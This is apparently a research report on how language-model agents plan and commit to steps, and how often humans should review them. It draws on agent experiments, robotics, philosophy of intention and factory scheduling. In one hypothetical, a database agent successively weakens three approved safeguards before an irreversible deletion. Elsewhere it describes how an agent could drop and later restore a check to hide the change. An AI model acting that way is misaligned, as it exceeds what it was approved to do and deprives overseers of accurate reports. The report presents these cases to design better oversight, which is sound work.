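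Readable sub-goals still have to match what the robot does. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, warns that language sub-goals need a reliable link to the physical scene and feedback that reveals mismatches. It also recommends tracking how old each sub-goal is, because a fast low level may be following one that no longer fits the situation.

There seem to be few experiments in which people inspect or correct an agent's sub-goals. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ten people each chose two sub-goals for two simple tasks, but they did not judge sub-goals chosen by an agent. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) usefully lets an expert correct the choice of sub-goals separately from checking whether the low level met them.

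The closest experiment is in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes a program for a robot arm, the arm runs it, and an image model checks whether the arm met each sub-goal. If a check fails, a person who saw the failure explains what to change, for example telling the robot to grasp the cup from the top. The system then rewrites the program and stores the lesson.

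Six people took part, each with two similar tasks. When the system kept the lessons from the first task, the average number of corrections it asked for on the second fell from 4.67 to 0.83. When nobody could correct it on the second task, it succeeded for four of the six participants if it had kept the lessons and for none if it hadn't. In a separate test on eight tasks, programs succeeded 81% of the time on average after an expert's corrections and 38% after an image model's. People noticed problems that were hard to detect from the camera images, such as the gripper letting go of an object too high above the table.

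*Q-OIL* (2026) is less encouraging about correcting single actions. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned, and took over when they thought they should. All eight knew how to operate robots remotely. They tended to step in once the robot had stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The two studies measure different things, so they can't show that people are better at correcting sub-goals than actions.

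Nobody in either study approved a sub-goal before the robot pursued it. Chen and colleagues asked participants for help only after an automatic check had failed, so if the robot had met a sub-goal in the wrong way and still passed the check, nobody would have had a chance to object.

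## What happens when language model agents commit to fewer steps?

In most tests from two controlled comparisons in 2026, language model agents that committed to fewer steps finished about as many tasks as agents that committed to a whole plan. They usually made fewer failed moves when important facts were hidden, but they used more model calls or more text. A third experiment instead varied how far ahead agents looked, and found large differences in success.

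### Acting on facts the agent hasn't seen

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* compared conservative agents, which plan using only observed facts, with aggressive ones, which assume the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. In one set of problems, an agent has to fetch a coin in a building with nine rooms. It knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent moves towards an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the connections, writes out the whole route and follows it until the simulator rejects a move, then writes a new route from where it is.

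In some runs the aggressive agents also received ten statistics about the buildings, for instance that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The researchers ran 100 of these problems with each of three models, DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. These are the averages over the three models:

| Agent | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
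|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |

With the statistics, aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls than conservative ones, but they still ran into a wall once or twice per problem. Without the statistics, they made only 13% fewer calls and failed almost three times per problem. The differences in calls and failures both grew with the distance to the coin. When the coin was five or six moves away, conservative agents made 6.6 calls and almost never failed, while aggressive agents with statistics made 3.9 calls and failed 2.9 times.

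Commitment accounts for only part of the 40% saving. The researchers count any use of unobserved information as commitment, so the conservative agents never received the statistics. A conservative agent that used them only to choose which room to explore first might have closed part of the gap. The statistics were also perfectly accurate, because the researchers calculated them from the same 100 problems. Background knowledge about a company's database is rarely that accurate.

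The way the agents used accurate statistics suggests that inaccurate ones could do real damage. In a second version of the test, the model wrote a formal description of the building, and a conventional planning program used it to find the route. Aggressive agents tended to describe the more likely connections as if they were certain. Gemini sometimes even included a connection that it had already observed to be absent. A database agent that starts out believing companies put the day before the month in dates might similarly keep converting dates on that basis after seeing records that prove otherwise.

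In the household problems, the agent has to move an object to another room, such as slippers to the hall cabinet. The house has five rooms with 15 pieces of furniture and containers, and the agent doesn't know what is where. It gets no statistics, so an aggressive agent has to rely on common sense about where people keep slippers. When the models wrote their own actions, DeepSeek and Qwen followed the same pattern as in the coin problems. Their conservative agents failed less often (1.3 times against 2.8 with DeepSeek, and 0.1 against 2.7 with Qwen) but made 50% to 60% more calls. Gemini attempted only ten problems for budget reasons, and its conservative agent also made slightly fewer calls.

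The exception was when the models wrote formal descriptions of the house. With DeepSeek, conservative agents failed 11.6 times per problem, compared with 10.7 for aggressive agents. They also made twice as many calls and solved fewer problems (63% compared with 75%). With Qwen, conservative agents failed 5.3 times per problem, compared with 3.1 for aggressive agents, and made three times as many calls, but they solved slightly more problems (30% compared with 26%).

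The researchers attribute the high failure counts to the difficulty of the household problems. The failures of these agents on the coin problems, which the researchers sorted by type, suggest another contributing cause. Conservative DeepSeek agents failed an average of 1.59 times per problem, and in 1.52 of those failures the model had the agent's location wrong, typically because it had copied the old location into its new description. An agent that replans more often has more opportunities to make this mistake.

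The study also tried two mixed strategies. In one, the agent starts out aggressive and turns conservative after a set number of failures. On the coin problems where models had the statistics and wrote their own routes, this reduced failures from 1.53 to 1.05 per problem and raised calls from 2.53 to 2.87. In the other, the model decides for itself how far to commit. When given the statistics, it behaved almost exactly like the aggressive agent, with 1.39 failures and 2.48 calls. A designer who wants a cautious agent should therefore probably build the caution into the harness. Turning cautious after a failure also doesn't protect against irreversible steps, because the first failure might be an irreversible one, such as a deletion.

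### Paying for a new decision after every step

In the coin problems the agent can't know the route in advance, but in many office tasks it can. For example, to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, an agent has to look up Google's headcount, identify Instagram's parent, look up the parent's headcount and compare the two. It can work out all these steps from the question.

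*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* compared full-horizon and step-by-step agents on 3,044 questions of this type, about two thirds of them on structured databases and the rest on Wikipedia. The full-horizon agents replanned only if a call returned no valid result. Both kinds of agent had the same tools, worked examples and prompts, except that one was prompted for the entire plan and the other for one action at a time. Each of four models answered every question three times with each method.

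The two methods were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the study's 20 combinations of model and dataset. Two of the exceptions came from Gemini-3-Flash, which was 15 and 17 points less accurate step by step on two of the database sets. In the third, Qwen3-235B did 10 points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions. Questions that needed longer chains of calls or more parallel branches were harder for both methods, usually by about the same amount. Making the tools stricter, for example by requiring the exact name of every database field, also mostly hurt both methods equally, although Gemini again lost more when it went step by step.

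The step-by-step agents used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the full-horizon planners, and typically two to three times as many. Every call includes the tool descriptions and the history so far, so the difference was largest on a dataset with 27 tools. Three of the four models wrote more output when they planned everything at once, probably because each replan lists the remaining steps again. GPT-5-mini was the exception because it reasons at length before every call. Input made up most of the tokens, so full-horizon planning still used far fewer overall. But providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, so the saving in money may be smaller.

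Some step-by-step agents also got stuck. On three of the datasets, Gemini repeated an identical call in 29% to 46% of questions when it worked step by step, and in at most 6% when it planned everything at once. For one question, the agents had to find out which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. When the search for the first director failed, the step-by-step agent reworded it twice and then sent the same query again. The full-horizon agent moved on to the second director and later searched for the first one again with a more specific query.

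The researchers suggest that a model that has to write out the rest of its plan is more likely to rethink its strategy than to retry a single action. If they are right, an agent could commit to only a few steps at a time and still avoid most of these loops by writing a rough version of the rest of its plan each time it replans.

These results apply to tasks in which a mistake wastes tokens but changes nothing. The agents only read data, and the researchers expect step-by-step planning to remain preferable when a task requires exploration. Full-horizon agents also depend on a tool to report errors. The aggressive agents in the coin problems could likewise learn of errors from rejected moves. In 809 of their plans, a move took them to a different room from the one they had named, and in 805 of those cases a move was rejected soon afterward in the same plan. An agent that swapped dates in a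 customer database would get no such warning.

### Looking further and committing to one step

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* gives a simple example of why an agent that replans at every step can still fail badly. Suppose a greedy agent picks whichever option looks most plausible as the next step. Option A scores 0.9 for plausibility but leads to a dead end worth nothing. Option B scores 0.6 but allows a second step worth 100. The agent takes A and misses the 100. The loss has no upper limit because the 100 could be any number.

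Simulating just one more step solves the problem, because the agent then compares a total of 0 for A with 100 for B. Keeping several candidates open doesn't solve it, because a beam search that keeps the eight highest-scoring options will drop B if eight dead ends score higher.

Any fixed look-ahead can fail in the same way if the reward comes just after the window ends. The paper proves that an agent looking k steps ahead on a task of H steps can miss as many as

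$$\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

rewards of the largest possible size. On a task of 61 steps, that is 20 rewards with a look-ahead of two and 10 with a look-ahead of five. The agent that never repaired its nightly import had this problem, and a good terminal condition would help here too.

Greedy agents often fell into such traps on the linked-fact questions described earlier. These are the averages over CWQ, WebQSP and a third set, GrailQA:

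| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The first step mattered most. The greedy, beam-search and two-step methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the agents to start correctly, and all three failed when the researchers forced the agents into a trap.

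FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation) is the paper's own method. For each decision, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. The agent simulates 16 paths, each up to three steps long. It favours branches that have gone well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole.
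4. Each action gets the average score of the paths that went through it, so what happens at the third step affects the value of the first.
5. The agent takes the best first action, observes the new state and starts again.

This is receding horizon planning with a look-ahead of three steps and a commitment length of one. The tests covered four models in each of two agent frameworks. On average, FLARE raised accuracy over the greedy method from 59.8% to 71.8% on CWQ, from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP, and from 76.5% to 87.8% on GrailQA. The two-step look-ahead scored about halfway between the two. A small Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choices in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other. These models are old now, but the comparison still shows how much a better way of deciding can make up for a weaker model. The errors that remained with FLARE were more often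 of other kinds, such as going round in circles or stopping too soon.

Little of this gain can come from short commitment, because the greedy agent also commits to only one step. In the paper's closest test of commitment, a household simulation, a ReAct agent succeeded on 61.3% of tasks. Adding a tree search and carrying out the whole resulting plan raised this to 73.5%, and FLARE reached 77.8%. However, FLARE also narrows the options and reuses earlier scores, so its 4.3-point lead over the full-plan agent may not be due to shorter commitment. With 200 tasks per method, the lead could also be due to chance.

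### Why the results seem to disagree

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* and *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* both use WebQSP and GrailQA. Planning the whole route usually made little difference to accuracy in the first paper, but looking ahead by just three steps added more than ten points in the second.

One reason is that the step-by-step agent in the first study sees the whole question and can think about later steps before it chooses a call, so it isn't greedy. A more important reason is that the two kinds of look-ahead use different information. The full-horizon agent writes its plan from the question alone. FLARE simulates its paths through the actual database, so it sees the true results of steps before it commits to them. An agent that has to predict what its commands will do wouldn't get the full benefit. The database agent could come close by first trying its next few commands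 on a test copy.

The studies also cover different combinations of look-ahead and commitment:

| Agent | Look-ahead | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | As far as observed facts allow | That short plan |
| Aggressive | To the goal | Until the simulator rejects an action |
| Step-by-step | One call, plus whatever the model considers while reasoning | One call |
| Full-horizon | To the answer | Until a call fails |
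| Greedy | One step | One step |
| FLARE | Three steps | One step |

In the first two studies, the agents that committed to less also planned less far ahead. The proposal recommends planning all the way to the goal and then committing to only the first part of the plan, but none of the six agents does this. Step-by-step and full-horizon agents were equally accurate, which is encouraging, but that comparison doesn't test the recommended combination.

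### When a short commitment pays

A rough calculation shows how hidden facts and costly failures affect the choice. Suppose a task has n steps, and every step after the first depends on a fact that the agent can observe only when it gets there. A conservative agent calls the model before every step at a cost of c, so it pays nc. An aggressive agent plans once and guesses the facts, and each guess is right with probability q. A wrong guess makes the step fail, which costs d and reveals the true fact, and then a new plan costs another c. The aggressive agent's expected cost is

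$$c + (n-1)(1-q)(c+d),$$

which is lower than nc when

$$\frac{d}{c} < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that a guess is correct. If guesses are right 80% of the time, committing to the whole plan is cheaper as long as a failure costs less than four model calls. At 50%, a failure has to cost less than one call. The length of the task doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the savings and the failures equally.

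An agent can almost never be sure enough of an irreversible step to justify skipping a call to the model first. If reconstructing deleted data takes 200 hours and calling the model takes a minute, the agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure before skipping the call made sense.

The coin problems allow a similar calculation from measured results. With the statistics, which were perfectly accurate, the aggressive agents saved 1.84 calls per problem but had 1.49 more failures, so they did better overall only if avoiding a failure was worth less than about 1.2 calls. Without the statistics, that threshold was about 0.2 calls. The strategy of turning cautious after some failures was the best of the three when avoiding a failure was worth between about 0.7 and 1.5 calls.

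An unreliable model can favour either choice. If its predictions are poor, q is low and short commitments are better, which agrees with the earlier results on how errors grow. But the model might also be bad at replanning. Suppose each replan goes wrong with probability r, and that this also costs d. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{d}{c + rd} < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The left-hand side never exceeds 1/r, however large d is. If guesses are right 95% of the time and more than about 5% of replans go wrong, replanning at every step is the worse choice no matter how bad failures are. The conservative DeepSeek agents that wrote formal descriptions got their location wrong in about one of every four calls, far above that 5% limit. A harness that filled in the location itself would remove most of those errors and make short commitments attractive again.

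All of this assumes that a wrong guess shows up as a failure. If it doesn't, the agent keeps building on the guess until something exposes the error, and then loses that work. But a harness can check for errors without calling the model. It could run forty commands from a single plan, count the rows after each one, and stop the agent at the first unexpected count. This would reduce model calls without letting the agent act for long on a false assumption, provided that the check could detect it.

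Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found a similar pattern, with people building agents to plan everything first in predictable environments and to interleave planning with action in unpredictable ones. They add that the field still lacks a clean test of whether predictability should determine this choice.

### Coarse plans above detailed steps

Several systems keep a coarse plan for the whole task and work out the details as they go. Plan-and-Act (2025) describes a system in which one model writes the plan and another carries it out. Its developers train the planner on successful runs, to which they add plans that would have produced them. The system revises its plan in response to feedback.

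*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) compared Plan-and-Act with an agent that writes one plan and never revises it. In ScienceWorld, a simulation that gives the agent feedback after each action, Plan-and-Act scored 45 against the other agent's 39 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 50 against 39 with GPT-4o. On Wikipedia questions, it answered 57% correctly against 55% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 48% against 61% with GPT-4o. The two agents differ in more than replanning, so these results are only a hint that replanning helps more when actions change the situation.

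Their own method, task-decoupled planning, divides a task into sub-tasks and records the dependencies between them. The agent working on a sub-task sees only that sub-task's description, the results it depends on, and its history so far. If something goes wrong, the agent replans only that sub-task. After each batch of sub-tasks, a supervising model can revise the ones that remain. In the database move, if copying the order history failed, the agent would replan that sub-task, and the plan for converting dates would stay the same.

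Task-decoupled planning used up to 82% fewer tokens than earlier planning methods, but its effect on performance was mixed. It beat Plan-and-Act in ScienceWorld with both models, but ReAct scored slightly higher than both methods with DeepSeek-V3.2. On a travel-planning test, no method met every requirement for more than 2.5% of trips. Confining replanning to one sub-task doesn't help much in meeting a budget that all the sub-tasks share.

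*RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the combination missing from the table above. Its agent writes a complete list of sub-tasks and starts only the first. If that sub-task is too big to be a single action, the agent breaks it down in the same way until it reaches an action it can take. When a sub-task ends, the software shows the model the rest of the list again, and the model revises it in light of what happened. The agent therefore always has a plan to the end of the task but commits only to the next action.

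The ReCAP paper compares ReCAP with ReAct, giving each method one attempt per task. The tests include Robotouille, a cooking simulation. In its harder version, some steps take time, so the agent has to work on something else while it waits.

| Test | Steps per task | ReCAP | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 1–10 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Household tasks | 4–25 | 91% | 84% |
| Robotouille | 10–57 | 70% | 38% |
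| Robotouille with waiting | 21–82 | 53% | 24% |
| Software fixes | 5–257 | 44.8% | 39.6% |

In the simulations, ReCAP's advantage was much larger on the longer cooking tasks than on the household ones. Some of it came from avoiding loops. When a lettuce was on the chopping board, ReAct kept putting an onion on top of it and taking it off again, while ReCAP moved the lettuce to a table and cut the onion.

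ReCAP cost about three times as much as ReAct on the 134 household tasks, $118 compared with $38. A single burger recipe took ReCAP 75 model calls and nearly $8 on average. At those prices, a designer wouldn't choose ReCAP for short tasks, where it gains little or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system. On the burger recipe, success fell from 80% to 10% when they allowed only three levels of sub-tasks, and to zero with two. But they didn't test an agent that writes the same list and follows it without revising it, so their results don't separate the benefit of replanning from the benefit of having a list.

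In these tests, no person read the list or approved an item before the agent started on it. A manager could easily read and approve it, because it is in ordinary language. But the model may rewrite the list after every sub-task, so the version the manager approves could be out of date a few minutes later.

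## How freely should the plan change between reviews?

Between reviews, an agent should be free to change its commands, but it should rarely change its stages, and it should ask before changing any condition on an irreversible step. The reviewer approves one version of the plan, but the agent works from later ones, and a series of small, sensible revisions can add up to a plan that nobody approved.

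Suppose the manager approves a plan to delete the old database on the second Friday, after three safeguards. The agent will compare every record in the two systems, run them side by side for a week, and have the finance team confirm that its reports work. On Tuesday the date conversion overruns, so the agent decides to compare only a sample of records. On Thursday it cuts the side-by-side run to two days to make up time. The following Tuesday the finance team is busy, so the agent decides to test the reports itself. Say each safeguard would catch a serious loss of data 90% of the time as approved, but only 50% of the time once weakened. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that a loss gets past all three is:

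| Version of the plan | Chance of missing a data loss |
|---|---|
| As approved | 0.1% |
| After the first Tuesday | 0.5% |
| After Thursday | 2.5% |
| After the second Tuesday | 12.5% |

Each of the three revisions multiplies the risk by five, so together they multiply it by 125. A manager who compares each plan with the previous one sees a single check become less thorough each time, while the line "delete the old copy on Friday" stays the same.

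Limiting the size of each revision doesn't solve this. Let $d(P,Q)$ be the share of stages that differ between two versions of a plan, and let $P_0$ be the approved version. After k revisions,

$$d(P_0,P_k)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} d(P_{i-1},P_i),$$

and the two sides are equal if every revision changes different stages. If each revision may change 5% of the stages, 20 revisions can replace the whole plan. The comparison that matters is with $P_0$. But an agent that could never revise its plan would have to ignore what it learned about the dates, so the manager has to decide how much stability to ask for.

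### Plans that others can rely on

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known argument for plans that are both unfinished and stable. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Someone who decides in January to attend a conference in June can book the flight and hotel later, but the decision already guides those choices. According to the abstract of Bratman's 2016 lectures, a partial plan settles some questions about the future, poses problems of means (how to get there), and narrows the possible solutions.

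None of this works if the person reconsiders the decision every morning. In an article on the stability of intention, Bratman argues that intentions should resist reconsideration because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with each other. People often keep an intention out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider it. Bratman also limits how much such a habit can justify, to avoid "rule-worship", or following a rule even when it plainly does harm.

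The database agent's coarse plan is partial in this sense, and the finance team relies on it when they keep Thursday free to check their reports. The results on interrupting options showed that an agent can do well by its own estimates if it drops a commitment whenever something else looks better. But those estimates may leave out the day the finance team wastes if the plan changes.

*Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) argues that Bratman's account needs another norm, mainly for cases where people abandon a plan without reconsidering it. The three weakened safeguards look like such a case. The agent had a reason for each change but never considered whether to give up the protection as a whole.

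### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how much commitment to its plan helps an agent that works alone. They used a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and with holes that appear and disappear at random. The agent scores points by reaching holes before they disappear, and its effectiveness is the share of available points it collects. Bold agents carried out their whole plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity.

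Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time on planning that rarely changed what they did. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Slower planning favoured the bold agents. Bold agents also improved if they replanned as soon as their target disappeared, so an agent can mostly stick to its plan and still respond to the few events that make the plan pointless.

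Nobody in Tileworld relied on the agent's plan, so the only drawbacks of changing it were planning time and lost progress. If other people have to rearrange their work after each change, the agent should be bolder, meaning that it should reconsider its plan less often.

### Nervous schedules

Manufacturers have decades of experience with this problem. They typically plan production over several weeks and update the plan each week, and each update changes what their suppliers have to make. Engineers call the resulting instability nervousness. *Revisiting Rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2017) describes a real company that sent its supplier new forecasts every week. For delivery in week 3, the company first forecast an order of 2,160 units, then 5,940 a week later, and finally ordered 5,400. The supplier has to rush production when the number rises at short notice, and is left with unwanted stock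 when it falls.

Rescheduling can also create the need for more rescheduling. IESE's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* (2010) describes Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier where four levels of staff adjusted the production plan. Order chasers pushed urgent jobs through, which delayed regular jobs and created more urgent ones. In 2003 the company gave all scheduling decisions to a control centre with ten planners and required the other units to follow its plans strictly. The backlog fell from 30,000 working hours to 2,500 in little more than two months. The company also introduced new software and got better information from the shop floor at the same time, so the stability of the plan explains only part of the drop.

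The usual remedy is to freeze the nearest part of the schedule and let planners revise only what comes after it. The simulations in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* suggest that freezing up to half of the planning horizon has only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs. *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems* (1993) found that freezing the whole schedule was best when the factory knew demand in advance. When demand was uncertain, freezing more of the schedule still made it steadier, but often raised costs and left more customers without goods.

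It also matters what gets frozen. Dural-Selcuk, Kilic and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing strategies*, simulated a business that reorders stock over 24 periods without knowing demand in advance. They compared its costs with those of the best possible policy, which decides when and how much to order only after seeing the current stock. These are the average extra costs over 216 test cases:

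| What the first plan fixes | Followed to the end | Replanned every period |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and size of each order | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Timing only | 1.6% | 0.2–0.3% |

A supplier who only needs to know the dates can therefore be given fixed dates for an extra cost of 1.6%. Fixing the order sizes too is more expensive, with a cost that rose from 5.2% for the steadiest demand to 21.2% for the most variable. Replanning every period is cheapest, but it lets the dates change again. For the database agent, the dates correspond to the stages that other people have to prepare for, and the order sizes correspond to the commands within those stages.

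### How long to freeze

Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994), in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, distinguish how often a factory replans from how much of the schedule it freezes each time. In their cost model, the length of the freeze usually mattered more. The best freeze was as short as possible when changes were cheap, but when they were expensive it was at least as long as the product's cumulative lead time, which is the time taken by the longest chain of purchases and production steps behind it. *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* also found that freezing was the most effective of three remedies for schedule instability when the freeze covered the lead time.

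Larger forecast errors hardly changed the best freeze length in the model. They made a frozen schedule more expensive to keep, because the factory needed more spare stock, but they also made the changes to an unfrozen schedule larger. An agent with poor predictions therefore doesn't necessarily need a shorter freeze. However, the model covers a single product and only includes errors about quantities, whereas an office agent may need a different plan altogether.

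Frequent rescheduling does not always lower costs. *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* (Zheng, Li and Li, 2025) compared schedules rebuilt at intervals of 1 to 12 hours in simulations of chemical plants. Rebuilding less often generally meant fewer changes to the schedule but higher costs, though in one case the 12-hour interval gave both the lowest cost and the fewest changes. The paper's method reschedules only when a disturbance is likely to affect the planned work too much, and it reuses parts of the old schedule. In most cases its costs were close to those of the best fixed interval, which was hard to predict in advance.

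### Agents that rewrite running work

*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how freely a language model agent should revise its work. The agent writes a program to do a job on a set of files. While the program runs, a language model reviews it and may keep it, edit the details of the next call, or replace the rest of the program. With reasoning switched on, the model completed 15 or 16 of 20 tasks when it could replace the rest of the program, and 13 when the program had to run unchanged. Without reasoning, a model with the same freedom completed between 10 and 13, so freedom to revise helped only when reasoning was on.

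Some runs failed because the model kept replacing plans that would have worked. In two failed attempts to sort files by date, it replaced the program 71 times in one and 62 times in the other. When Ning and colleagues let each replacement run unchanged, 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 reached the goal.

Yet forcing the agent to stick to its first revision didn't help. Across 23 runs in which the model had replaced the program, keeping only the first revision turned none of the failures into successes and turned three successes into failures, because the first revision had only partly fixed the program and later ones had finished the repair. Ning and colleagues also tried freezing each new program for five calls. This reduced the text the models wrote by 19.4%, and the agent completed 13 of 20 tasks instead of 14. In the task it lost, the agent without a freeze had switched to reading 300 files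 in one batch, while the agent with the freeze missed this shortcut and ran out of calls. A difference of one task in 20 could easily be chance, but these results give no reason to expect that a freeze will make an agent more successful.

When a plan has to change, a small repair may be enough. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning systems on travel itineraries that a traveller had accepted but could no longer follow because of a cancelled flight, full hotel or closed attraction. In 500 cases with a single disruption, repairing the affected part solved nearly as many as replanning the whole trip, and the successful repairs kept much more of the accepted itinerary.

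### Rules for the database agent

The first rule is to freeze the near part of the plan. The agent may not change, drop or reorder the stages due before the next review, although it can still choose the commands within them. The factory results suggest that the freeze should last at least as long as other people need to react. If the finance team needs two days' notice, the agent can't move the team's check in the two days before it's due. Researchers have tested freezing in simulated factories and, over five calls, in language model agents. They measured costs and task success, so the benefit to a human overseer is an inference.

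The freeze should bind the agent but not the manager, and the agent must always be free to stop. If the row counts don't match, the agent should halt in a safe state and report the problem, even though the stage is frozen. This exception is also an inference. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which studies users who change their minds while an agent is working, concludes that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Likewise, the manager's freedom to override a frozen plan is of little use after the deletion.

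Outside the frozen segment, the agent should make the smallest change that solves the problem. The travel results support this rule directly, although they come from a task where software can check whether the new plan is feasible.

The harness should also record all differences from the last approved version of the plan. These could be sorted using a method from work on coding agents. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) scores separately whether an agent skipped phases of its plan, did them in the wrong order, or did things outside the plan. Some successful runs also departed from the plan, apparently to good effect, so a recorded difference is a reason for the manager to look, not proof that something is wrong. The record has to cover completed steps too. Otherwise an agent could drop a check on Wednesday, move the data, and restore the check on Thursday,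 and Thursday's plan would match the approved one. If the agent kept postponing a repair, the record would show it as one day later each morning. Researchers have used such scores to analyse agents, but nobody has tested whether the record would help a manager.

The last rule limits the total change since approval. Planning researchers often measure stability on a scale from 0 to 1, as Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, explains, by dividing the changes by the largest changes possible. A similar score for an agent would be

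$$D = \frac{\text{total weight of stages changed, dropped or added}}{\text{total weight of stages in the approved plan}},$$

with a new review as soon as D passes a limit. Suppose the database plan has eight ordinary stages with a weight of 1, plus the deletion and its three safeguards with a weight of 5 each, for a total of 28. With a limit of 0.15, the agent could change four ordinary stages (4/28 ≈ 0.14) without asking. Weakening one safeguard (5/28 ≈ 0.18) would bring in the manager on the first Tuesday, when the chance of missing a data loss was about to rise from 0.1% to 0.5%.

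Factories use a similar weighting. Lin and colleagues describe companies that attach a prohibitive cost to changes in the nearest periods and smaller costs to changes in later periods. But the limit for AI agents and the numbers in this example are inferences.

The limit also works only if the harness can detect a change. If the plan just says "compare the records", the agent could weaken the safeguard by switching from the full comparison to the sample, and the plan's wording would stay the same. The approved plan should state that the agent will compare 100% of records, run both systems for five working days, and get confirmation from a named person in finance. Ordinary software can then check each condition before allowing the deletion.

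## Where should humans check the agent, and how often?

A person should check the agent before each irreversible step, soon after a surprise, and otherwise often enough that ordinary mistakes do little damage. These checks don't have to coincide with replanning. The database agent might replan every minute while its manager reviews it once a day, because replanning requires only a call to a model, not the manager's attention.

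### The clock, surprises and irreversible steps

The simplest approach is to schedule checkpoints at fixed times, such as every afternoon. These reviews happen even if neither the agent nor anyone else has noticed a problem. But the manager will sometimes review a plan that didn't need checking, and a fault that occurs at nine in the morning can do damage until the afternoon review.

Control engineers have an alternative called event-triggered control. In *Learning-based Event-triggered MPC with Gaussian processes under terminal constraints* (2021), the controller works through its stored plan and makes a new one only when a chosen condition requires it. One natural condition is surprise. *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (2026) measures it as the distance between the state the controller observes and the state it predicted,

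$$e(k) = \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert.$$

The controller replans when this distance passes a threshold or when a maximum interval has gone by. The threshold adapts to keep the average time between replans, counted from the start, at or above a requested value, though two replans can still come close together. A manager might similarly want at most one interruption a day on average, but accept two in one morning if it goes badly.

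Using the trigger to call a person extends these papers, which use it to call on a computer. Before each stage, the database agent would have to write down what it expects, for example 1.2 million rows in 40 minutes with fewer than 50 rejected records. The harness would compare the results with these numbers and stop the agent if they differed too much.

A designer has to decide how far the agent can deviate from its plan before triggering a check. *A Decentralized Event-Based Approach for Robust Model Predictive Control* (2018) gives the controller a range of acceptable values for each variable at each step, and requires the trigger to preserve stability and the existence of a valid next plan. Nobody can derive such ranges for moving a database, so a designer would probably start with tight limits and loosen the ones that keep raising false alarms.

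Some faults, like the swapped days and months, cause no surprise. A mistaken deletion can also go as predicted, so irreversible steps need a separate trigger based on what the agent is about to do.

### How long between scheduled reviews?

An illustrative calculation shows what the interval between reviews depends on. Suppose faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and each one adds d hours of repair work for every hour it goes undetected. The manager reviews the work every T hours. Each review takes c hours and catches any given fault with probability q.

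A fault arises on average halfway between two reviews, so it waits T/2 for the next one. The manager needs 1/q reviews on average to catch it, which adds 1/q − 1 further intervals. The fault therefore goes undetected for T(1/q − 1/2) hours on average, and the total cost per hour is

$$\lambda d\,T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right) + \frac{c}{T}.$$

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

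$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda d\,(1/q - 1/2)}}.$$

Say a fault arises every 20 hours (λ = 0.05), d is 1, and a review takes half an hour:

| Share of faults each review catches | Best interval | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 hours | 0.22 hours |
| Half | 2.6 hours | 0.39 hours |
| One in five | 1.5 hours | 0.67 hours |

A less reliable reviewer should review more often, although a busy company might instead drop reviews that rarely find anything. Without any reviews, a fault in an 80-hour job would go undetected for 40 hours on average, wasting 2 hours for every hour of work. Even a reviewer who catches only one fault in five would make that loss much smaller.

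The review interval doesn't have to match the table exactly. Doubling or halving the formula's interval raises the total cost by only 25%.

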